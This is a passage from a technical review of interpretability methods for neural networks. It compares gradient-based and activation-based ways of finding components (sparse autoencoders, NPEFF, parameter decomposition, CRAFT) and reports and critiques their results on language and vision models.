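Deshpande's results show that squared error doesn't determine how well a reconstruction preserves probe predictions. In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2, the new objective reduced the distortion of these predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%, while the reconstruction error stayed the same or fell slightly. But preserving what a probe can decode is a different aim from preserving what the model uses, because a probe can adapt to the reconstruction and the rest of the model can't. The new autoencoders preserved the model's output distribution about as well as ordinary ones on average, and did worse on a task that requires the model to work out which of two people receives something. On another model, Pythia, they did no better when probes could use only a few latents.

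Jacobian SAEs, introduced by Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, also use derivatives but don't weight anything by its influence on the output. They train one autoencoder on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and add a penalty on the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |∂zʸᵢ/∂zˣⱼ|.

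Here x and y are the input and output of the MLP, and zˣ and zʸ are the corresponding latents. The penalty is meant to make each output latent depend on only a few input latents, so that a researcher can trace how the MLP computes it. With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full table of derivatives would have about a trillion entries. But for each token only k latents are active on each side, so at most k² of its entries can be nonzero.

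On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the connections became much sparser and the reconstruction only slightly worse. Training a pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder (72 minutes versus 33 in a test on the smallest model). A latent can have a few clean connections within one MLP and still have no effect on the model's final prediction, so this method addresses a different question from gradient weighting.

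### End-to-end training

Braun and colleagues dropped the comparison of activations altogether. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the frozen model, and minimize

KL(ŷ, y) + φΣ|zᵢ|,

where y and ŷ are the output distributions with the original activations and with the reconstruction, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. For small errors, this is close to using the Fisher cost. For large errors, it measures the actual change in the output, which the Fisher cost only estimates. The gradients pass through the later layers during training, but the finished autoencoder encodes a token from its activations alone.

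Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders with 46,080 latents on GPT-2, using about 410 million tokens. With the same number of active latents, end-to-end autoencoders increased the model's prediction loss less than 45% as much as ordinary ones did. Giving the ordinary autoencoders more latents or twice as much data made no noticeable difference. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

The objective is weak because many different activations can produce the same output. In the game example, the activations for a level with background and a saw are (6, 0, 1), and the value estimate is −3.4. An autoencoder trained only on that estimate could return (0, −0.68, 0), which also gives −3.4 but represents the saw as a negative amount of coin. A distribution over thousands of tokens is harder to match by accident than a single number, but different activations can still produce the same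 one.

In GPT-2, autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output left the activations in later layers much further from the originals than ordinary autoencoders did, even when the output was equally accurate. Training them from a different random start also gave quite different latents. This instability probably comes from the output objective, because all of these autoencoders already had a penalty on activation strength, which greatly improved consistency in Delisle and Tan's experiments.

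Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version that also penalizes squared error in the activations of all later layers. This made the latents consistent between runs and brought the activations in later layers almost as close to the originals as ordinary training did. It kept most of the gain in efficiency, as a comparison at layer 6 shows:

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
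|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A language model rated this version's latents at least as interpretable as those from ordinary training. Directions were less closely clustered in both end-to-end versions than in ordinary training, but more closely clustered in gradient SAEs. Using the model's output in training therefore does not have a consistent effect on the dictionary's geometry.

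In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) perturbed activations along the directions of individual latents. They found that end-to-end latents had no stronger effects on the output than ordinary ones, even though end-to-end latents are trained on the output. Olmo and colleagues attribute to them the hypothesis that end-to-end autoencoders exploit regions of activation space that the model doesn't normally visit. If so, a small set of latents can reproduce the output together without any of them being especially useful for steering.

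### Larger models and short fine-tuning

Olmo and colleagues tested gradient SAEs only on the GPT-2 family. End-to-end training has been applied to models as large as Gemma-2-2B, which is still small by current standards. On that model it still improves prediction loss, but it is much less clear that it improves the features.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the training can use squared error alone. The method trains on 475 million tokens in the ordinary way and then on 25 million tokens with the loss

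½(‖x − x̂‖² + α·KL),

resetting α on every batch so that the two terms are equally large. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the loss of the original model and the loss with the reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, though not with 20, and took about half as long.

The reduction in computation can be far greater when researchers train several autoencoders at once. Ordinary training can run the model only up to the chosen layer and use the stored activations for all of them. End-to-end training has to run the whole model forward and backward for each autoencoder. Karvonen estimates that for six autoencoders in a middle layer, this could make the model's part of the computation up to 48 times as large.

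The success of such a short final stage of training suggests that ordinary training chooses a better dictionary than the original complaint implies. Karvonen found that even an adjustment to the autoencoder restricted to rank 2 captured more than half of the benefit. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model and leaves the autoencoder unchanged. Karvonen found this slightly less effective, and combining different kinds of adjustment added little. Much of the damage to the output therefore seems to have a shared and fairly simple cause, which researchers can correct without learning new features.

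Karvonen also ran SAEBench, which tests how useful latents are for interpretability. For autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, fine-tuning improved concept detection from single latents and made it easier to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. But the fine-tuned autoencoders were worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. For TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and inconsistent.

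Full end-to-end training scored notably lower than ordinary training on several tests, even though its prediction loss was similar. This is possibly because it has to process whole passages in order, so each batch contains many related tokens, while ordinary training can shuffle them. Changing the batch size from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference, but Karvonen did not try this for full end-to-end training. Karvonen also suggests that the tests may favor neatly separable concepts, and that the model's own features may be less separable.

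Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, had more success on SAEBench by using gradients between training runs. They use Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct the activations from a small set of latents and also from larger sets that include it. After training one on Gemma-2-2B, they score each latent in the smallest set by |zᵢ(dᵢ·∇L)|, the same product that gradient SAEs use (with dᵢ scaled to length one). A latent's overall score is the 99th percentile over tokens, which favors latents that repeatedly have large effects over those with one extreme value.

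Each round keeps the smallest group of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, copies their encoder directions into a new autoencoder, and trains everything else from scratch. After seven rounds, the core consisted of the 197 latents, out of about 65,000 in the dictionary, that both of the last two rounds had selected. New autoencoders built around this core scored better than ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on several SAEBench tests. In the main version, however, the limit on active latents doesn't apply to the core, so the two kinds of autoencoder are not equally sparse.

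Martin-Linares and Ling use the gradient only to decide which directions to carry over, so their finished autoencoder needs neither a backward pass nor the next token. It learns its final dictionary by minimizing ordinary squared error, while 197 of the encoder directions are chosen by influence and held fixed from the start.

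## Factorizing gradients with respect to weights

All the methods so far describe an input using the activations of one layer. Researchers can instead use the gradient of the output with respect to the network's weights, which covers every layer. Each component is then a direction in which to change the weights.

Weight gradients are closely related to attributions. Suppose the weight wᵢⱼ connects unit j to unit i in the next layer, and the output y changes at the rate gᵢ as the total input to unit i changes. Then

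∂y/∂wᵢⱼ = gᵢaⱼ.

Multiplying the gradient with respect to wᵢⱼ by wᵢⱼ and summing over all the units i that unit j feeds gives aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ, the attribution of unit j. A weight gradient is therefore one connection's share of an attribution, without the factor wᵢⱼ.

The missing factor can matter, as the three-channel game example shows. The value estimate is 0.1·background + 5·coin − 4·saw, so its gradient with respect to those three weights is the list of activations. For an input with background and a coin, that is (6, 1, 0). Background again has the largest entry, although it contributes only 0.6 to the output and the coin contributes 5. In earlier layers, gᵢ includes the effect of all the later weights, so the gradient reflects influence on the output as well as activity.

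### Gradient clustering

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) use weight gradients to group a language model's predictions. They hypothesize that a model's abilities consist of discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Two predictions that depend on the same piece should depend on the same weights, so their gradients should be similar.

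For each token, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and scale it to length one. They then convert the angle between each pair of gradients into a similarity score and group the tokens with spectral clustering, a standard method for clustering items by their pairwise similarities. Because this takes a lot of compute, they use a model with only 19 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and 10,000 tokens. They choose tokens to which the model assigned a probability of at least about 90%.

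Many but not all of the 400 clusters were coherent. Most involved predicting a single token, usually for a consistent reason. Some were more abstract, such as one where the model continued different numerical sequences.

Placing each token in exactly one cluster assumes that only one mechanism produced each prediction. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of increasing size, the loss on a typical token fell at several sizes rather than all at once. If their hypothesis is right, several skills therefore contribute to most predictions.

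### Non-negative per-example Fisher factorization

*Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) points out that selecting confident, correct predictions biases gradient clustering toward simple linguistic patterns. The paper's method, NPEFF, lets several components contribute to each example. It also uses the whole output distribution as the target, so it doesn't require correct answers.

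1. For each example, compute the gradient sᵥ of log pᵥ with respect to the weights, where pᵥ is the probability of answer v. These gradients define the example's Fisher matrix, F = Σᵥ pᵥsᵥsᵥᵀ, which works like the earlier one for activations but measures sensitivity to changes in the weights.
2. Store F in compact form. For a model with 360 million weights, F would have about 130 quadrillion entries. But F = GᵀG, where G has one row, √pᵥ sᵥ, for each possible answer. When there are too many answers, Matena and Raffel use 8 or 16 random mixtures of these rows and then reduce them to four.
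3. Shorten each row by random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix made up mostly of zeros, with some entries of 1 and −1. This leaves 8,192 or 16,192 numbers per row and approximately preserves the inner products between rows, which are what the factorization relies on.
4. Scale every Fisher matrix to the same overall size, so that a few unusual examples don't dominate.
5. Approximate each matrix as a non-negative sum of rank-one matrices, Fᵢ ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ with Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0, minimizing the squared error. Here hⱼ is the direction of component j, and Wᵢⱼ is its strength on example i.
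6. Alternate between updating the strengths, using a multiplication rule similar to one for NMF, and updating the directions by gradient descent. The first 1,000 steps update only the directions. If the initial directions fit badly, the rule can set the strengths to zero, and multiplication can't bring them back.
7. Convert a direction from the projected space back to the weights using compressed sensing, which looks for a vector with few large entries whose projection matches hⱼ. This assumes that each component depends on a small part of the model's weights.

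NPEFF's components can only add together, as in NMF. Suppose one example is sensitive only to the first of two weights, another only to the second, and a third equally to both. Their normalized Fisher matrices have (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. NPEFF can reproduce all three with one component per weight, while clustering has to group the third example with one of the others or leave it by itself.

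The entries of hⱼ can be negative, but hⱼ and −hⱼ give the same matrix hⱼhⱼᵀ. A component therefore identifies a line in weight space, but not which direction along that line strengthens a behavior.

The result also depends on the random start. Matena and Raffel matched components from different starts, using 512 components on a sentiment task. The average cosine similarity between matched components was 0.85 for their directions and 0.61 for their strengths (1 would be identical).

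### Components that follow the label or the prediction

Matena and Raffel mainly tested NPEFF on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, using four tasks:

- SST2: deciding whether a passage from a movie review is positive or negative.
- YAT: assigning a question to one of ten topics.
- CLINC150: identifying which of 151 intents a request expresses.
- TriviaQA: answering trivia questions, with the whole vocabulary available for the first token of the answer.

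The factorization used 512 components for SST2 and CLINC150, and 2,048 for the other two datasets. Human raters found a theme in the top examples of 78% of the components they saw for YAT and 90% for TriviaQA. They found a theme in no more than 3% of the random groups of examples included as a check.

These themes are only approximate. In one SST2 component, the top examples praised someone's work on a film. Rewriting them to be negative reduced the component's average strength from 0.192 to 0.014, and removing people's names reduced it to 0.094. But the component had a strength of zero on several newly written reviews that praised directors and actors by name.

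To compare methods without relying on raters, Matena and Raffel looked at the 16 examples on which each component was strongest. A component is tuned to a prediction if the model gives all 16 the same answer, and tuned to a label if all 16 have the same correct answer. It is *tuned to labels but not predictions* if only the second is true. For example, the top 16 reviews might all be positive even though the model classifies five of them as negative. Such a component tracks something relevant to the task that other influences can override, which is a sign that several mechanisms contribute to the prediction.

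This table shows the share of components tuned to labels but not predictions:

| Method | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 15.0% | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| NPEFF, predicted class only | 14.6% | 0.34% | 1.8% |
| Gradient clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse autoencoder on activations | 0.98% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| SVD of gradients | 1.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| SVD of activations | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

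TriviaQA is missing because it has no fixed set of labels. NPEFF did far better than the autoencoder on SST2 and CLINC150, but its lead on YAT was small. The results were similar on a larger SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters and on GPT-2 Medium, where the YAT shares were 4.3% for NPEFF and 2.5% for the autoencoder.

A component can count under this measure because of just one wrong prediction among 16 examples with the same label, while a component whose top examples the model gets right can't count, however meaningful it is. SST2 also contains overlapping fragments of the same sentences, so a component can collect examples with matching labels partly by responding to repeated text.

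Matena and Raffel also used the components to study why solved examples in a prompt improve performance. The model's accuracy on SST2 was 63.8% with no solved examples and 91.6% with six. They built a simple classifier from the components found without solved examples. It adds up the strengths of the components associated with each label and chooses the label with the larger total. The classifier was 88.7% accurate and agreed with the model's six-example predictions 89.0% of the time.

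They conclude that much of the improvement comes from adapting existing behaviors to the task's format. This is plausible, but they used correct labels to decide which components count toward which class. The classifier's accuracy shows that the components contain information about sentiment, but it doesn't show that the model combines them the same way when it sees solved examples.

### Changing only the signal

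The two rows for singular value decomposition (SVD) give the most direct comparison between gradients and activations. Matena and Raffel applied SVD, which gives the same directions as uncentered PCA, to both weight gradients and activations, so only the signal changed.

On SST2, 1.4% of the gradient components (about seven of 512) were tuned to labels but not predictions, compared with 0.4% of the activation components (about two of 512). The gap was similar on the larger SmolLM2 model (1.6% against 0.6%) and almost disappeared on GPT-2 Medium (1.4% against 1.2%). On YAT with SmolLM2-360M, neither set of components included any.

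Gradients thus have at most a small advantage here, and even that may not be due to their information about influence, because the activations came from one token at the output of the residual stream, while the gradients covered the weights of all the layers. SVD is also not a sensitive way to compare the signals, because it forces all the components to be perpendicular. Applying NPEFF's own factorization to activations would have been a better test, but Matena and Raffel did not try this.

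The SST2 results also suggest that the choice of factorization matters more than the choice of signal. In the version of NPEFF limited to the predicted class, 14.6% of components were tuned to labels but not predictions. Gradient clustering and SVD used the same gradients, but their figures were 0% and 1.4%. One reason for the clustering result is that, with two classes, the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability reverses direction when the prediction changes, which makes clustering more likely to separate examples by prediction. The reversal doesn't affect NPEFF because a gradient s and its negative −s give the same matrix ssᵀ.

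### Bias toward the predicted class

The limited version, G-NPEFF, replaces the Fisher matrix with ssᵀ, where s is the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top answer. On YAT, computing ssᵀ takes about 0.4 seconds per example, or about 11 hours for 100,000 examples on one GPU. The Fisher matrix takes 3.5 seconds per example, or about four days for the same set, and an activation takes 0.013 seconds, or about 22 minutes.

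With two classes, the version that takes less compute loses no information. The probabilities add up to one, so p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ = 0 and the two gradients lie on the same line. The Fisher matrix is then a multiple of ssᵀ, and after normalization the two methods factorize the same matrix. The small differences between them on SST2 must come from random starts or numerical approximations.

With more than two classes, the gradient for a single class can miss much of how the weights affect the model's predictions. Suppose the model gives a question a 60% chance of being about health, 30% about sports and 10% about family. If a change to the weights moves probability from sports to family, the log-probability of health stays the same. The Fisher matrix captures this change, but the gradient for health does not.

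As a result, most components from the version that needs less compute are tuned to a prediction. On YAT, which has ten classes, the share was 94.7%, compared with 35.7% for the full method. It was 87.1% versus 22.9% on CLINC150 and 85.7% versus 27.4% on TriviaQA. These components may still help explain why the model chose its top answer, but they are much less likely to represent evidence for an answer it rejected.

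### How fair is the autoencoder comparison?

The autoencoders had several disadvantages. Matena and Raffel trained them only on the task data, with the activations of one token per example. For SST2, that gave 60,000 different activations, each used about 3,500 times in training. Researchers normally train sparse autoencoders on millions of different tokens or more. The autoencoders for SST2 and CLINC150 also had only 512 latents for 960 units, so if the model represented more than 512 features, they could not give each one its own direction.

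The choice of layer may have mattered too. A relevant feature could be easy to find in a middle layer or at an earlier token, but hard to isolate in the final token's activations at the end of the network. The comparison therefore shows that NPEFF is better than this particular use of autoencoders, not that weight gradients are generally better than activations.

Matena and Raffel also left the autoencoders out of their intervention test, because latents do not correspond to weight changes the way NPEFF components do. But they could have ablated the latents, or steered with them, and measured the effect on the same examples.

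### Moving the weights

The intervention test changes the weights along one component's direction, after removing most of its overlap with the other components. It then measures the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions. The ratio in this table is the average divergence on the component's top 16 examples, divided by the average on random examples:

| Method | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
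|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| NPEFF, predicted class only | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.79 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.55 | 4.48 | 2.34 | 3.95 |

For NPEFF, the edits changed the predictions on a component's own examples 12.5 to 45.1 times as much as on random ones. The component's examples had slightly smaller Fisher matrices than average before normalization, so they were not simply more sensitive to every change. The differences between the two versions of NPEFF may be noise, since the ratio for the full method ranged from 9.4 to 21.6 when Matena and Raffel repeated the CLINC150 test from five random starts.

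The method should produce high ratios partly by design, because a component tends to be strong on an example whose Fisher matrix is large along hⱼ, and that matrix estimates how much a step along hⱼ will change the prediction. The test confirms that the estimate still works with random projection, compressed sensing and a step of realistic size. But KL divergence measures only how much a prediction changed, not whether disrupting a component associated with health questions, for example, made the model worse at recognizing them.

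*Gradient Atoms* includes a more specific test. It learns a sparse dictionary from the loss gradients of 5,000 documents used to fine-tune Gemma-3 4B, after rescaling the gradients so that directions with a large effect on the loss don't dominate. Each dictionary entry, or atom, is a direction in which the fine-tuned weights can be moved. Moving them along one atom raised the share of responses with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the opposite way reduced it to zero.

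Most of the atoms were less promising, however. Only 43 of the 500 had a coherence (the average cosine similarity between the full gradients of an atom's top documents) above 0.1. Of the five atoms in the steering test, the most coherent one raised its target behavior, yes-or-no answers, by only 12 percentage points, while the one for bulleted lists had a coherence barely above 0.1. All five could suppress their behavior to some extent, but general damage to the model can also do this, and the test did not compare them with random changes of the same size. Large changes along the yes-or-no atom did make the responses incoherent.

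### Decomposing the weights themselves

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, factorize the weights instead of their gradients. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into a sum of components. For each input, it uses gradient attributions to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the top-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty favors components with simple, low-rank matrices. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with only small errors, but it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for realistic networks. Braun and colleagues also warn that the attributions become unreliable when gradients saturate.

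Later work divided over whether to keep the gradients. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) returned to factorizing the gradients themselves. They take the gradient of the divergence between the model's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input, because comparing an output with itself would give a zero gradient. The method worked well on toy models, but its reconstruction error was 40% on one attention block of a small language model. They also question whether gradients, which are local estimates, work for every circuit.

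The direct successors stopped using gradient attributions to choose components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, argue that attributions are often poor approximations of a component's importance. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and train a small network to predict how far each piece can shrink on a given input without changing the output. During training, they test those predictions by shrinking the pieces predicted to be unimportant by random amounts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) keeps this definition of importance but notes that ablation is also an imperfect measure of causation, because components interact.

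*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with 67 million parameters. In addition to shrinking pieces at random, the training searches for the combinations that do the most damage. The model needed an average of 205 of about 10,000 pieces at each token position, and keeping only those raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The pieces were not fully robust, since a 20-step search for harmful combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, but a 160-step search produced 25. The method uses gradient attributions only after training, to trace how the pieces affect one another.

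## Factorizing activations first and ranking the factors by influence

The main alternative to all these methods is to factorize the activations in the ordinary way and then measure how much each component affects the output. Suppose a factorization approximates the activations on one input as a = Σ zᵢdᵢ + e, where zᵢ is the strength of component i, dᵢ is its direction and e is the error. If g is the gradient of the target output, then

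a·g = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·g) + e·g.

Each term zᵢ(dᵢ·g) is the attribution of one component, so researchers can rank the components by it.

The main advantage of this approach is that researchers can reuse one dictionary for many outputs. Training a sparse autoencoder takes millions of tokens, but scoring its latents for a new target takes only one backward pass per input. An attribution matrix changes with the target, so researchers have to factorize a new matrix for each target. Components found in activations are directions in activation space, so researchers can ablate or add them without conversion. They also describe what the model represents, including things that don't affect the chosen target.

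The usual objection is that ranking can only reorder the components that the factorization found, and an influential feature may not be among them. Olmo and colleagues make this argument about autoencoders trained only on activations, which tend to neglect features with small activations but large effects.

Both arguments apply to the three-channel game example. With three components, NMF on the activations finds all three channels, and ranking them by total absolute attribution puts them in the right order: coins (10), saws (8) and background (1.2). With only two components, NMF may miss the saws. If it does, its reconstruction of the fourth input, which contains only a saw, is close to zero. Both components then get scores close to zero for that input, and nearly all of its value estimate of −4 is in the error term e·g.

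The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the dictionary is big enough. The error term is a partial check, since a large e·g means the components leave out something influential. A small e·g is less informative because errors can cancel.

Few studies directly compare the two approaches. Melander and colleagues compared attribution and activation components, but did not rank either kind by influence. In CoinRun, ranking the 16 activation components by influence would probably have put the coin and buzzsaw components near the top.

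### CRAFT and Sobol indices

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of this approach to explain image classifiers one class at a time.

1. Collect the images that the model assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Take random crops of these images and record the activations for each crop, averaged over positions.
3. Apply NMF to the resulting table.
4. Score each component by its Sobol index, a measure of importance from sensitivity analysis.

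If a component is hard to understand, they repeat the factorization at an earlier layer, using the 10% of crops where the component is strongest.

An older method, TCAV, scores a component by the gradient of the output along its direction. Fel and colleagues avoided this because gradients in large vision networks are noisy, and more so in layers far from the output. To compute a Sobol index, they instead multiply each component's strength by its own random number between 0 and 1, pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, and see how the output Y varies. The total Sobol index of component i is

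Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where M₋ᵢ stands for all the random multipliers except the one for component i. It is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other multipliers were fixed.

When the output is a weighted sum of the strengths, a component's index is its squared attribution divided by the sum of the squared attributions. On the game's second input, background contributes 0.6 and the saw contributes −4, so their indices are about 0.02 and 0.98. Squaring removes the sign, so the saw would get the same index if it raised the value estimate by 4.

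The index also counts interactions. If the coin is behind a locked door and the value estimate is 5·coin·key, the output is 5M₁M₂ when both are present. The coin's and key's multipliers each account for 3/7 of the variance on their own, and their interaction accounts for the other 1/7. Each total index includes the interaction, so each is 4/7 and together they add up to more than one.

To test the ranking, Fel and colleagues removed components from most to least important and measured the class's logit. Over more than 100,000 images, the logit fell faster when Sobol indices determined the order than when TCAV scores did. But both methods ranked the same components, so this test cannot reveal an influential feature that NMF missed.

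They also asked people to study explanations of a classifier's decisions and then predict its output on new images. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations. For telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, the best heatmap method 1.34, and ACE, an older method that clusters activations, 1.15. On a task with leaves, the scores were closer: 1.15, 1.13 and 1.05, in the same order. On a third task, with two kinds of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people who saw its explanations did worse than those who saw none.

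### Extraction and importance as separate steps

Clustering, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders can all extract components from activations, and most attribution methods can then score those components instead of pixels. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two separate steps, so researchers can combine any extraction method with any suitable measure of importance.

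They prove that in the layer just before the logits, several simple measures, including gradient times activation and integrated gradients, are optimal on three standard tests of faithfulness. The logit is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, and therefore of the components' strengths, so the score zᵢ(dᵢ·g) is exactly how much the logit would fall without component i. The extra computation for Sobol indices therefore gains little in this layer. Earlier layers have no such guarantee.

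Fel and colleagues judge the extraction step by other criteria, such as reconstruction error and stability. In the classifier ResNet50, PCA had a slightly lower relative error than NMF (0.54 against 0.57), but its components changed much more when the data changed (0.38 against 0.14, where lower is more stable). None of the criteria involves the model's output, so a factorization can do well on all of them and still lack a feature that the model needs. In their example, every picture of a dog shows the dog's head, so the head doesn't vary within the class and PCA may leave it out.

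They also cluster the images of a class by the importance scores of every component on each image, to find groups that the model classifies for similar reasons. For espresso, the model's classification depends on foam in one group, latte art in another, and the handle of the cup in another. This again analyzes a table of attributions, but the columns are components instead of units.

### Ranking latents by their gradients

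*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an early example of the same approach in a language model. It describes writing a prompt by hand, choosing tokens that do and do not fit the behavior of interest, and ranking the latents by activation times the gradient of the difference in logits. In a GPT-2 autoencoder with 131,072 latents, this method quickly found a latent for profanity. Setting that latent to negative values made the model swear much less, though the model sometimes still copied profanity from the prompt.

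Shu and colleagues compared this kind of ranking with a ranking by activation. They used a published autoencoder for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct and questions about short passages that the model answered correctly. For each question, they averaged each latent's score over the tokens, set the highest-ranked latents to zero at every token, and checked whether the model still gave the exact answer:

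| Latents removed | Correct, ranked by activation | Correct, ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half of the active latents (about 51) | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The gap was wider in later layers. At layer 31, removing half of the active latents left 69.5% of answers correct with the activation ranking and 6.5% with the gradient ranking.

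The top halves of the activation and influence rankings overlapped by only 18%. For two questions about the same passage, about 90% of the top latents by activation were the same, compared with 50% by influence. The activation ranking seems to depend mostly on the passage, and the influence ranking more on the question.

This result supports factorizing first, since an autoencoder trained without gradients had learned latents that the answers depended on. It doesn't show that the dictionary contained every influential feature. The test favors the gradient ranking, because the gradient is computed from the same answer that the model then has to reproduce. Removing a latent could also damage the model's ability to answer questions in general.

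The selected latents were much less effective for steering. Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top ten latents with those from another question about the same passage, to see if the model would answer the other question. The model's output matched the other question's answer exactly in 8.0% of cases with the gradient ranking and 4.6% with the activation ranking.

### Selecting latents for steering

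Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure each latent's influence with a single intervention instead of a gradient. They multiply the latent's direction by the model's final matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. Then they amplify the latent while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the resulting rank and probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens. This output score takes one forward pass.

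They also compute an input score, which is high when the tokens that activate a latent are the same ones it promotes. Few latents in Gemma-2 have both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, most latents respond to the input and have output scores near zero, while high output scores appear mainly in the last third. For example, one early latent activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

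When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens in a short continuation rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens.

AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent test. A language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Filtering raised the combined score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. ReFT-r1, which learns from labeled examples of each concept, scored 0.630 and 0.401 at the same layers. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

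Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier, lower published scores for autoencoders, but their filtered scores are only 1.9 and 1.2 times their own unfiltered ones. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose latents failed the filter, while the published scores for other methods cover all concepts. The filter identifies which concepts a dictionary can steer, but doesn't provide a better latent for the rest.

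Even when the dictionary contains the right latents, the highest-scoring ones may not be the best choice. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked latents by statistics such as the difference in average activation between desired and undesired text. They combined the top 100 into one steering direction, then replaced the lower-ranked half with latents drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

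They attribute this partly to feature splitting, since some of the latents that share a concept can rank low. Adding latents with directions similar to the top ones raised the average success rate in every setting, usually by less than two percentage points. A gradient ranking could have the same problem, because splitting a feature also divides its influence among several latents.

Scores that depend on promoted tokens can miss latents that work through later layers, as can the steering test for gradient SAEs. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used only the weights of the model and the autoencoder to find that about a quarter of latents in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent group of tokens. Some of the others may instead change the next layer's attention queries, an effect that a gradient can capture.

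### Components that steer without gradients

Shafran and colleagues generated 200 sentences about 20 concepts, recorded the activations of an MLP's units, and factorized them into 100 components with semi-NMF. In each component, they kept only the 1% of units with the largest weights. They multiplied these weights by the units' output vectors and added up the results to get the direction that the component writes to the residual stream. Their factorization uses no gradients, and they don't rank the components by influence afterward.

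They compared the components with three baselines. Two were sets of autoencoder latents: 100 drawn at random from published autoencoders for MLP outputs, and all the latents of small autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences. The third, difference-in-means, takes the average activations on sentences that express a concept and subtracts the average on sentences that don't, so it needs labeled examples.

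In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, semi-NMF steered better than both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested, and it often matched or beat difference-in-means. The absolute scores were low, though. In Llama, the average combined score for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 to 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer.

In GPT-2 Large, the components for the seven days of the week shared a core set of units. Amplifying this core raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units found only in one day's component raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others.

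These results are strong evidence that researchers do not need gradients to find components that affect the output. Gradients may still be useful, because Shafran and colleagues did not apply the same factorization to attributions. Their data also made the task easier for activations. The sentences were about a few chosen concepts, so those concepts were common in the table, whereas the argument for using gradients is that they help find features that are small or rare.

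The advantage over published autoencoders may also come partly from choosing their latents at random. Arad and colleagues found that most latents steer poorly, so a random sample is a weak baseline. The small autoencoders were a closer match in size and data, but they were hard to train on so few sentences. A fairer test would compare the most influential components from each method.

### Ranking single units

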